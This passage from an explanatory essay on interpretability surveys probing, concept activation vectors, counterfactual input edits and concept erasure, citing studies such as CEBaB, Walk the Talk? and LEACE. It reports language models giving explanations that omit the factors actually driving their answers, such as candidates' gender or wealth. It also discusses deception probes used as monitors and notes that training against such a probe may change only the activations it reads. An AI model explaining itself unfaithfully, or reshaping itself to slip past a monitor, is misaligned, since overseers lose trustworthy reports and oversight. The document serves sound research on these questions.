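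Their steering test does not depend on this regression. They shifted the activations by the difference between two types' means, and compared the result with shifts of the same size in 20 random directions. The targeted shift did slightly better on average, but the reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random shifts did at least as well. With so few comparisons, the test could have missed a modest effect. The study gives good reason to distrust the 100% score, but leaves open whether the model represents types of reasoning.

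A better design keeps the format fixed while the concept varies. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with written directions for walking around a grid. Probes that told these prompts apart from logic puzzles scored 100% at every layer of one model, probably because only the walking prompts contained words like "forward". The researchers therefore also trained probes on the walking prompts alone, to predict whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the starting point. Accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 90.4% across ten models, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In eight of the ten, however, the probes were most accurate at the first layer, before the network had done much computation. Those probes may still have been detecting individual direction words rather than a position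 the model had worked out.

Position in a text can be a confounder too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by telling early states from late ones. The paper tests for this by shuffling the success labels among states at the same position and training new probes on the shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps the success rate at each position, so a probe that had learned only position would do equally well on either set of labels. The probes trained on the true labels did better in all 50 cases, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

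### Predicting the activations from the concepts

A researcher can also deal with correlated concepts by running the prediction the other way. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe an encoding probe, a regression that predicts the activations from several labelled features at once. The contribution of a feature is the increase in unexplained variance when the researcher leaves it out:

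contribution of j = U(all features except j) − U(all features),

where U is the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to explain. If word identity already accounts for everything that grammatical category would add, leaving out grammatical category costs nothing, however easy it is to decode.

An encoding probe can give sharply different results from ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores are not comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of possible answers. The encoding probe measured both on one scale, and the sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker did. In a version of the model retrained to recognise speakers, the sounds were still decodable from the top layers but contributed almost nothing.

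In the text model BERT, grammatical features improved the prediction of activations even when the regression included a vector for each word. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT encodes grammar as well as vocabulary. However, the word vectors only approximate word identity, so the grammatical features may improve the prediction by supplying facts about words that the vectors leave out. Shen and colleagues also warn that the size and richness of each feature set affect its measured contribution. Encoding probes are observational, so a large contribution shows that a feature accounts for much of the variation at the probed layer, but not that later layers use it.

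### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, the 2018 method that gave colour the maximum score in the coloured-bar experiment although colour had no effect, goes a step beyond decoding. Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced it, call the probe's direction v a concept activation vector. For an input x and a class k, TCAV computes

S(x) = ∇y_k(h(x)) · v,

the rate at which the class score y_k rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

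The derivative is a property of the network, but the direction v is only associated with the named concept, because v comes from whatever distinguished the examples with the concept from those without it.

The 2018 method includes a significance test that compares the score with scores for directions fitted to random sets of images. This guards against meaningless directions but not against confounded ones. In a network that classifies by orientation, a direction labelled "colour" that actually tracks orientation will easily score higher than random directions. The score also depends only on the sign of S(x), so a concept with a tiny effect on every image scores higher than one with a large effect on half of them.

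### Do later layers use what the probe found?

A probe may correctly find a concept in activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that certain linguistic properties didn't help with the task, but probes still recovered them. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, and training doesn't necessarily remove information that a task doesn't need. Models could also encode properties that varied at random.

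Only an intervention can settle whether later layers use the information a probe finds. Amnesic probing, for example, removes what a probe can decode and measures the change in behaviour. Such interventions need random directions as a control, because almost any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both text and images. For each model they computed the direction v from the mean image representation to the mean text representation. They then removed some or all of each activation vector's component along v while the model answered questions that contained no images:

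h ← h − α(h·v)v,

where α = 1 removes the whole component. Probes with access to the full activations distinguished walking directions from logic puzzles almost perfectly in both models, with 100% accuracy at every layer of Chameleon and at least 99.9% in BAGEL.

The interventions gave different results. At layer 5 of Chameleon, removing the component lowered accuracy on the walking questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic puzzles by 5.6, a gap of 33.2. In BAGEL, which has separate pathways for interpreting and generating images, removing the direction for the interpreting pathway gave a gap of −7.3. Accuracy fell slightly more on the puzzles than on the walking questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

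The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed the whole component from one layer of Chameleon but only 30% of it from each of seven layers of BAGEL. Probes limited to the direction v were also more accurate in Chameleon (100%) than in BAGEL (73%). Even so, the near-perfect scores of the full probes did not indicate which intervention would work.

Zhang and colleagues also scaled their random controls so that each removal was as large as the real one. Without scaling, removing a random direction would remove almost nothing, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most activation vectors. In that test on Chameleon's first eight layers, the real direction produced a gap of 15.2 points, and the random directions produced an average gap of −1.9 points.

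### A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, some parts of that direction may matter far more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, a probe from earlier research separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

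They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features. The SAE approximates h as a sum Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is active. They ranked the features by probe alignment and by output sensitivity. Probe alignment is |w·d_i|, the absolute dot product of the probe's direction w and the feature's direction. Output sensitivity is the average size of ∂M/∂f_i, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

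The two rankings had little in common. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the correlation between the full rankings was 0.10.

The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. Subtracting features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. But subtracting the probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, while subtracting the shared features changed it by 5%.

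The 27% comes from removing 54 shared features, and the contrast between groups was smaller in other tests. With 23 features in each group and five resamplings of the data, the shares of answers flipped were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shares were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

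The researchers selected the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, which helps explain why removing them changed the output more. But a comparison of sets of 16 features shows that sensitivity alone does not explain the result.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alignment combined with activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
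| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output sensitivity only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the features in the first row by how well they explained the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature was as well as its direction. They used no information about the model's output, yet this set flipped the most answers, close to the 18.1% that flipped when they removed the probe's whole direction. The probe had therefore found something that the model uses. Judging a feature's importance from its direction alone failed because a feature can align closely with the probe and hardly ever be active.

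It is less clear what the features represent. In one test, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of consistent control over the output. However, the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements beforehand, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. It also made the answers less accurate, so it did not restore honesty.

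These results come from one probe at one layer of one model, analysed with one SAE. Another probe might have given a different list of features. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with penalties of different strengths. All were at least 98% accurate on their training data, but the 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely between the weakest penalty and the strongest.

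### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A low score can mislead too, because the model may use a concept that the probe fails to detect. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two activations is on, and all four combinations are equally common. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four correctly, and one trained by logistic regression does no better than guessing. But a later layer with two hidden units can compute the concept and use it. A probe can also miss a concept because the researcher recorded activations from the wrong layer or token.

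In Jin and Rinard's grid world, the linear probe scored lower than the more flexible probes on every measure, both before and after correcting for the probe's own contribution. The linear probe therefore missed part of what the model represented. Flexible probes are less likely to miss such information but more likely to learn the task themselves. Subtracting a suitable baseline, where one exists, makes them safer to use.

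A probe can also perform poorly on a direction that strongly affects behaviour. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the direction between text and images had a far larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions. Yet a probe limited to this direction distinguished walking questions from logic puzzles with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions and 100% for a linear probe on all the activations. This contrast is limited because the probe and the intervention concerned different tasks. Removing the direction mainly affected questions about coloured objects and barely changed the answers to the walking questions.

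Interventions can miss a concept for a similar reason, if the direction they remove is badly estimated. This happened in the larger Chameleon-30B when Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction without passing real images through the model. Removing it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they estimated it again from real images, removing it from a middle block of layers produced a gap of 33.2 points.

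### When prediction is enough

None of this is a problem if the claim is only about prediction. A developer who wants a warning when a model is likely to deceive a user needs activations that predict deception, whether or not they cause it. Sometimes the concern is that information can be decoded at all. Shen and colleagues give the example of a speech model that stores the speaker's identity. This is a privacy risk even if the model never uses the information, because anyone with access to the activations can recover it.

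The correlation must still hold where the monitor runs, and a test on balanced data can overstate how reliable its alarms are. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, which makes it 97% accurate when the two are equally common. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 answers the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each alarm, but not if the system automatically blocks flagged answers.

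Using a probe as a monitor can also undermine the correlation between its score and deception. If developers train a model to keep the score low, the model may learn to deceive less, or the training may only change the activations the probe depends on. The same can happen more slowly if they build several versions of a model and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms. They therefore need a way to detect deception without the probe, and need to check the probe against it after each round of training.

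## Changing a concept in the input

The most direct way to find out whether a concept drives an output is to change the concept in the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. The analyst did this when she rewrote restaurant reviews to praise the service. The test doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on a commercial model that outsiders can only prompt. It measures the concept's total effect, which Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect and write as E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)], where f(x) is the model's output for input x. The intervention do(C) is difficult to carry out on a real photograph or text.

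### Edits compared with correlations

Goyal and colleagues built image sets that they could edit exactly. Besides the set with coloured bars, they made one by pasting a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and trained a network to tell the two rooms apart. They compared the effect of the edit with the TCAV score and with the plain difference E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0], which involves no editing.

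| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | Effect of editing | Difference without editing | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, colour | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
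| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Both correlation-based scores were too high in every row. The unedited difference mostly reflects how the researchers composed the data. If the two orientations are equally common, a perfect classifier that did not use colour would show a difference of 0.20 on the first set of bars and 0.96 on the second. The measured values were 0.21 and 0.97, although colour had no effect in one network and a large effect in the other.

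The network ignored colour when 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars in the training data were red, but used it when the shares were 98% and 2%. A strong correlation is therefore a reason to test whether a concept affects the output, but does not show that it does.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Changing a concept in a text means rewriting it, so Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews. The crowdworkers changed what each review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, one aspect at a time, and tried to keep everything else the same. An aspect could become positive, negative or absent. The result was 15,089 texts. Each text then received five judgements of how it rated each aspect and five overall scores from one to five stars.

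In 99% of cases, a majority of judges agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. The researchers then formed counterfactual pairs from texts that shared an original and differed in the label of only one aspect. For a pair (x, x′), the concept's effect on a model f is f(x′) − f(x).

The star ratings show how a model's response to an edit compares with that of human readers. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for readers and for BERT, a language model trained to predict the stars.

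| Aspect | Readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of numbers as well aligned. The ranking is the same, but BERT responded about 45% more strongly than the readers to service and about 37% more strongly to ambiance. One possible reason is confounding in the training data, where good service tends to go with other things that readers like. The training set contained only one version of each review, so it had no pairs that differed only in service.

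### Predicting the effect of an edit

Most explanation methods try to estimate a concept's effect without an edited text. CEBaB gave researchers a way to score these estimates. Each method used a review to predict how the model's output would change if a concept in the review changed, and its error was the distance between the predicted and actual changes. Abraham and colleagues tested six methods, including TCAV and CausaLM. Feder and colleagues had proposed CausaLM for separating a politician's name from the tone of an article.

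The comparison also included a very simple baseline. To estimate what would happen if a review's service remarks turned positive, it finds another real review with positive service remarks and the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, then compares the model's outputs on the two. This baseline was the best method overall for BERT. Only two of the six other methods matched or beat it on any of the three error measures.

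The comparison was not quite fair, because the baseline used predicted labels for all four aspects and was given the change to estimate, while TCAV and CausaLM had neither. Still, it is a poor result for methods with full access to a model's weights to do worse than looking up a similar review.

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used the edited reviews for training as well as evaluation. A causal proxy model is a second network that learns to match the original model's output on ordinary reviews. It also learns to predict the original model's output on an edited review, given only the unedited review and a special token that means, for instance, "make the service positive". After training, it can predict how an edit would change the original model's output even if nobody has written the edited review.

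Another version reserves a block of the proxy's activations for each concept. Instead of adding a token, it replaces the block for service with the one the proxy computes from another review that is positive about service. Only that block carries information about the change, so training pushes the proxy to store the concept there.

For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74 by one measure, and both kinds of proxy had an error of 0.45. When the researchers replaced the human edits with real reviews that matched on the other aspects, the token version's error rose to 0.63, still below that of the earlier method. A simpler method received the same human edits as extra training data but did not learn to predict the response to an edit, and its error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The gain seems to come from training on pairs rather than from more text.

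A proxy predicts what the original model will do, but the proxy's tidy blocks of activations do not show where the original stores anything. The proxies were also trained and tested on edits by the same pool of crowdworkers, so they may have learned some of those workers' habits. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original, since it rates reviews about as accurately. Its blocks would then be part of the model in use.

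Wu and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples of human edits, asked it to edit new reviews, and ran the original model on the edited reviews. This method needed no training and was usually only slightly worse than the best proxy.

### Comparing a model's reasons with its behaviour

Researchers can test far more concepts when a language model writes the edits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used such edits to check whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that affect it. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs and cited her skills or age. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100 runs, and it never mentioned gender in either set of runs.

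The full method automates this with a helper model, GPT-4o, which lists the distinct concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages. For each concept, it gives the current value, plausible alternatives and a broader category such as "identity" or "behaviour". It then rewrites the question once for each change. Some rewrites remove a concept so that a reader can no longer tell its value, and others change the value, often by swapping a detail between two people.

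The model under study answers the original question and every rewrite 50 times. The effect of a concept is the average, over its rewrites, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ_y p′(y) log(p′(y) / p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the rewrite. D is 0 if the answers do not change. With natural logarithms, a shift from 90–10 to 50–50 between two answers gives about 0.51. D has no sign, so it gives the size of an effect and not which answer gained.

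Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of p, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions. The model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If gender matters in many hiring questions, for example, its estimated effect in another hiring question moves towards a sizeable one, but the direction depends on the data for that question.

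GPT-4o also judges whether each explanation implies that a concept influenced the answer, which gives the share of explanations that do so for each concept. Matton and colleagues define a model's faithfulness on a question as the correlation between these shares and the concepts' measured effects. A score of 1 means that the shares are proportional to the effects.

#### Social bias

The study used 30 questions designed to bring out stereotypes, most of which have no right answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 (90% interval 0.42 to 1.00), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) and GPT-4o 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86). The intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking is uncertain. All three models are more than two years old, and the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

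One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the men's actions were open to interpretation. It always attributed its answer to the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never to their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help.

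In another question, GPT-4o had to choose which of two people was trying to buy drugs, a Black man fidgeting with his pockets or a White woman asking about prices. It chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time when race and gender were stated, and 95% of the time when they were removed.

Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, and that the model's explanations leave this out. The edits show that the mention of identity matters, but not that safety training is the reason, although it is a likely one. Replacing details revealed a different problem in GPT-3.5, which was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when the question described him as rich. Its explanations never mentioned income.

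As a check, the researchers looked separately at five questions that the text clearly answers, such as who stayed in the car. On these questions, the models should use the stated facts and say that they did, and all three models scored 0.95.

#### Medical questions

On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. The researchers only removed concepts this time, because they could not judge whether a changed test result was plausible. One question concerns a young woman with anorexia who has collapsed. Removing the statement that she was alert and oriented changed Claude's usual answer from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Claude never cited her alertness, but it always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had a much smaller effect.

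The medical scores are harder to trust than the others. In the same question, removing the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any model. But the patient also refuses meals and calls herself fat, so a model can still work out the diagnosis. A model that relies on the diagnosis and says so would then look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing related concepts together.

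Another weakness of the score, for both sets of questions, is that a correlation ignores the absolute size of the effects. When asked whether a wheelchair user or a jogger was productive, GPT-4o kept answering that it did not have enough information, and no concept had an effect above 0.03. In every explanation, GPT-4o attributed its answer to what the two people were doing. It still scored 0.80, higher than its average. The separate effects and explanation rates are therefore more useful than the score that combines them.

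Later work has asked models to edit the input themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model makes a prediction, then tries to flip it by changing the input as little as possible. The researchers run the model on the edited input to check whether the prediction flips. This tests whether a model can anticipate its own behaviour, not whether its stated reasons are the real ones. A successful flip also may not isolate one concept, since the smallest edit that works may change several at once.

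### How an edit can mislead

#### The edit changes a second concept

Suppose the restaurant analyst hires an editor to add praise for the service, but the editor also adds praise for the food to one in ten of the reviews that did not have it. The share of reviews with F = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and so does the share of positive outputs. The analyst would report an effect of 0.05 for service, although the true effect is zero.

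For the question about buying drugs, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the two people's races, and it changed their genders as well. They relabelled the concept as "social identities", which describes the edit correctly but no longer isolates race. They also checked 50 rewritten questions from each set by hand and found errors in 6% of the social-bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. Some edits changed too much, and others missed some mentions of the concept.

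The remedy is to relabel every concept after the edit, using judges who do not know the intended change, and to keep only the pairs that differ in one label. CEBaB did this for its four aspects. Relabelling cannot detect a change in something nobody labelled, such as how angry the reviewer sounds, but a record of the edits helps. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) prompts the editing model to make subtle changes and describe exactly what it changed in the text, which a person can then inspect.

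After removing a concept, researchers also need to check whether the model can still infer it from the remaining text, as in the anorexia example. They can ask people, or the model itself, to guess the removed value. If the guesses are much better than chance, the removal has failed. Replacing the value is often safer, because the text then explicitly states a new one.

#### The text becomes unnatural

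A model may respond to an edit's clumsy wording instead of the changed concept. CEBaB's editors often had to rewrite much of a review to make the intended change, which gave them many chances to introduce such wording. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any incoherent questions among those it had written, but it rarely flagged any and was sometimes wrong when it did. They also read 100 of the questions and found one that was incoherent. Even coherent text, however, can differ in style from what the model usually receives.

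Control edits can measure how much the editing itself influences the output. The editor rewrites some reviews without changing any concept, or changes a concept and then changes it back. The outputs should stay the same, so any shift comes from the editing. Comparing two edited texts, one for each value of the concept, also helps because both have the editor's style. Goyal and colleagues proposed two similar tests for generated images, which also suit text. Changing something that must matter should produce a large effect, and changing an irrelevant detail should produce none. Failing either test is good evidence that an estimate is wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

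#### The edit measures a direct effect when the question was about the total

Suppose a model that screens job applications accepts a candidate with probability 0.2 + 0.1D + 0.4J, where D = 1 if the candidate has a degree and J = 1 if she has held a senior job. Among applicants, having a degree raises the chance of having held a senior job from 0.3 to 0.8. Adding a degree to a CV and changing nothing else raises the probability of acceptance by 0.1. If the candidates really had the degree, more of them would also have held senior jobs, and their average probability of acceptance would rise by 0.1 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3.

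Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The direct effect, 0.1, shows how the model treats the degree itself. The total effect, 0.3, also depends on how degrees affect careers, which is a fact about the world, not the model. Matton and colleagues chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to name the concepts that influenced the answer without going through another concept. A researcher can avoid confusing the two effects by drawing the arrows between concepts before editing, and stating which concepts the editor holds fixed and which may change as a result.

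In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built test sets for total effects. They wrote a causal model for each of three tasks: detecting disease, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence. The causal model produces a value for each concept, and a language model turns these values into a text, guided by a template and a persona for the writer. To make a counterfactual, they hold the template, persona and random factors fixed, change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again.

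This gives an exact effect for the artificial world Toker and colleagues defined, which human editing cannot provide. But a language model may change unrelated wording when one value in its instructions changes, even with no randomness in its choice of words. They count these changes as part of the concept's effect, so their counterfactuals are less useful for isolating a concept from the style that goes with it.

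In their results, as in CEBaB's, methods that look up a similar text in the collection did best, though here the texts were synthetic and a network trained on the task judged their similarity. Even these methods left substantial room for improvement. The researchers also found that some commercial models, such as GPT-4o, barely responded to demographic concepts. They suggest that post-training may be the cause, which fits the behaviour that Matton and colleagues saw when identities were present in both versions of a question.

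### When nobody can edit the input

Sometimes the inputs are scans that only a specialist could alter convincingly, or the researcher has a log of past inputs and outputs and can no longer run the model. She then has to estimate the effect from what she has. If she has measured a set of variables that blocks every back-door path, she can use the adjustment formula. For service praise in the restaurant example, food praise is such a variable:

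P(positive | do(S = s)) = Σ_f P(positive | S = s, F = f) P(F = f).

She compares reviews with the same value of F and then averages the results. The outputs are all positive for reviews that praise the food and never positive for the rest, whatever they say about the service. The effect of S is therefore zero within each group, and the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both values of S.

The misleading figure of 0.82 came from the same two groups with different weights. When the analyst only sorted the reviews by S, she weighted the groups by P(F = f | S = 1), which is 0.82 for food praise and 0.18 for no food praise. The adjustment formula instead weights each group by its share of the full collection, which is 0.5.

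The baseline that did well on CEBaB follows the same idea, since it compares reviews that agree on every other aspect. This adjustment still leaves some error, because two reviews with the same four labels can differ in many other ways that affect the output. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders. A researcher cannot hold the pixels fixed instead, because the concept affects the output through them.

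#### Concepts that never come apart

The formula needs reviews with every combination of S and F. If reviews praise the service exactly when they praise the food, there are no reviews from which to estimate P(positive | S = 1, F = 0). A model that follows the food remarks, one that follows the service remarks and one that requires both would give identical outputs on every review. A regression may still produce a number for each concept, but that number comes from the form of the regression, not from the reviews.

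Near-perfect correlation between two concepts is almost as bad as perfect correlation, because the estimated effect can depend on very few inputs. Suppose only two reviews praise the service but not the food. If one of them gets a positive output by accident, the estimate of P(positive | S = 1, F = 0) rises from 0 to 0.5. With half the weight on reviews that do not praise the food, the estimated effect of service rises by 0.25. A researcher should therefore report how many inputs she has for each combination of concepts. If a combination has none, she needs edited inputs or new data.

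#### Learning the graph from data

Adjustment also requires a causal graph, which the researcher may not have. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, proposed learning the graph from labelled concepts and the model's outputs. Their method allows for unmeasured common causes. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent when some set of the others is held fixed. It then works out the direction of the remaining links as far as the data allow, given that the output cannot cause a concept in the input.

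Suppose the restaurant model follows the food remarks in 95% of reviews and errs at random in the rest. The analyst has recorded S, F and the output, but not the quality of the restaurant. S and the output are independent once F is fixed, so the method removes the link between them and correctly rules out service praise as a cause. The link between F and the output stays, but food praise may cause the output or the two may share an unmeasured cause.

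The analyst can settle this by also recording whether each review mentions the signature dish. Suppose these mentions make food praise more likely and are unrelated to service praise, but become correlated with service praise when she fixes F. F must then be a collider between them, with arrows coming into it from both sides. If F and the output only shared a hidden cause, F would also be a collider on the path from service praise to the output, and fixing it would make those two correlate. They stay uncorrelated when she fixes F, so the arrow must run from F to the output.

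This reasoning assumes that no correlation means no link. It fails when two effects cancel each other out, or when the sample is too small to reveal a weak correlation. The learned graph is most useful for choosing which concepts to edit in later tests.

#### Labels that carry a bias of their own

All these methods rely on concept labels, which may themselves be confounded. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman proposed a correction for recorded labels of the form c = d + h(u), where d is the true concept and h(u) is the influence of another factor that also affects the input. They replace each label with its average among inputs of the same class, train a network to predict these averages from the input, and then predict the class from the network's estimates.

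Suppose 80% of scans from ill patients and 10% from healthy ones show a shadow, and annotators tick "shadow" for an extra 10% of scans when the scan is dim. If half the scans in each class are dim, the average shadow label is 0.85 for ill patients and 0.15 for healthy ones. Both averages are 0.05 too high, so the difference of 0.70 between the classes is correct. Dimness also no longer helps the network predict whether a patient is ill.

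The correction fails if dimness is related to the illness. If all the scans of ill patients are dim and none of the others are, the averages are 0.90 and 0.10, and the difference is too large. Averaging also discards all variation within a class. With only two classes, each concept has two averages, so every concept that differs between the classes separates them equally well, and nobody can tell from the averages which one matters. The method therefore suits problems with many classes, such as identifying bird species, better than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

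## Removing a concept from the activations

When nobody can convincingly edit a concept out of the input, a researcher with access to the network can try concept erasure, which means editing the activations so that a probe can no longer decode the concept from them. The output should then change if later layers use the concept and stay the same otherwise. The test works only if the edit removes the concept and nothing else, which is difficult when the concept is correlated with others.

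### Iterative nullspace projection

A widely used eraser is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). For a yes-or-no concept, it has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations h, and call its weights w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation vector: h ← h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w. Now w·h = 0 for every input, so this probe always gives the same answer.
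3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

One round of removal is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information about the concept. For a concept with many values, such as part of speech, the probe has a weight vector for each value, so each round removes many directions.

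### Amnesic probing of BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

One control removed the same number of random directions. A second gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. But accuracy can also recover when INLP has removed other things, because the labels may make up for their loss.

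Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
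| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but erasing the boundary information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

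Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs information about grammatical relations, but their result is weak evidence for this. Erasing the information meant removing 738 directions from activation vectors with 768 dimensions, which destroys almost everything. The resulting 87-point drop was only 5 points larger than the drop from removing random directions. The evidence is stronger for coarse part of speech, where the drop was 28 points larger than with random removal.

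In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, although it was trained to predict hidden words. When the word was hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57% before anything was removed. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to 55%. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 4.7%, but so did random removal, so that test gives no evidence that BERT uses them.

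### The smallest edit that works

INLP removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes cannot recover a concept if and only if inputs with and without it have the same mean activation vector. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score on the group's mean, so equal means give both groups the same average score. If the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, Jensen's inequality then implies that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations.

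Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, with a constant term allowed, that changes the activations least in average squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, let ẑ(h) be the best least-squares prediction of the concept from the activations. LEACE then replaces h with

r(h) = h − (Cov(h, ẑ) / Var(ẑ)) (ẑ(h) − E[ẑ]).

In other words, it predicts each activation from ẑ and keeps only the part that this prediction leaves unexplained.

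INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer of BERT over 20 rounds to erase 18 part-of-speech tags, and a probe could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods also give different answers about where part of speech matters most.

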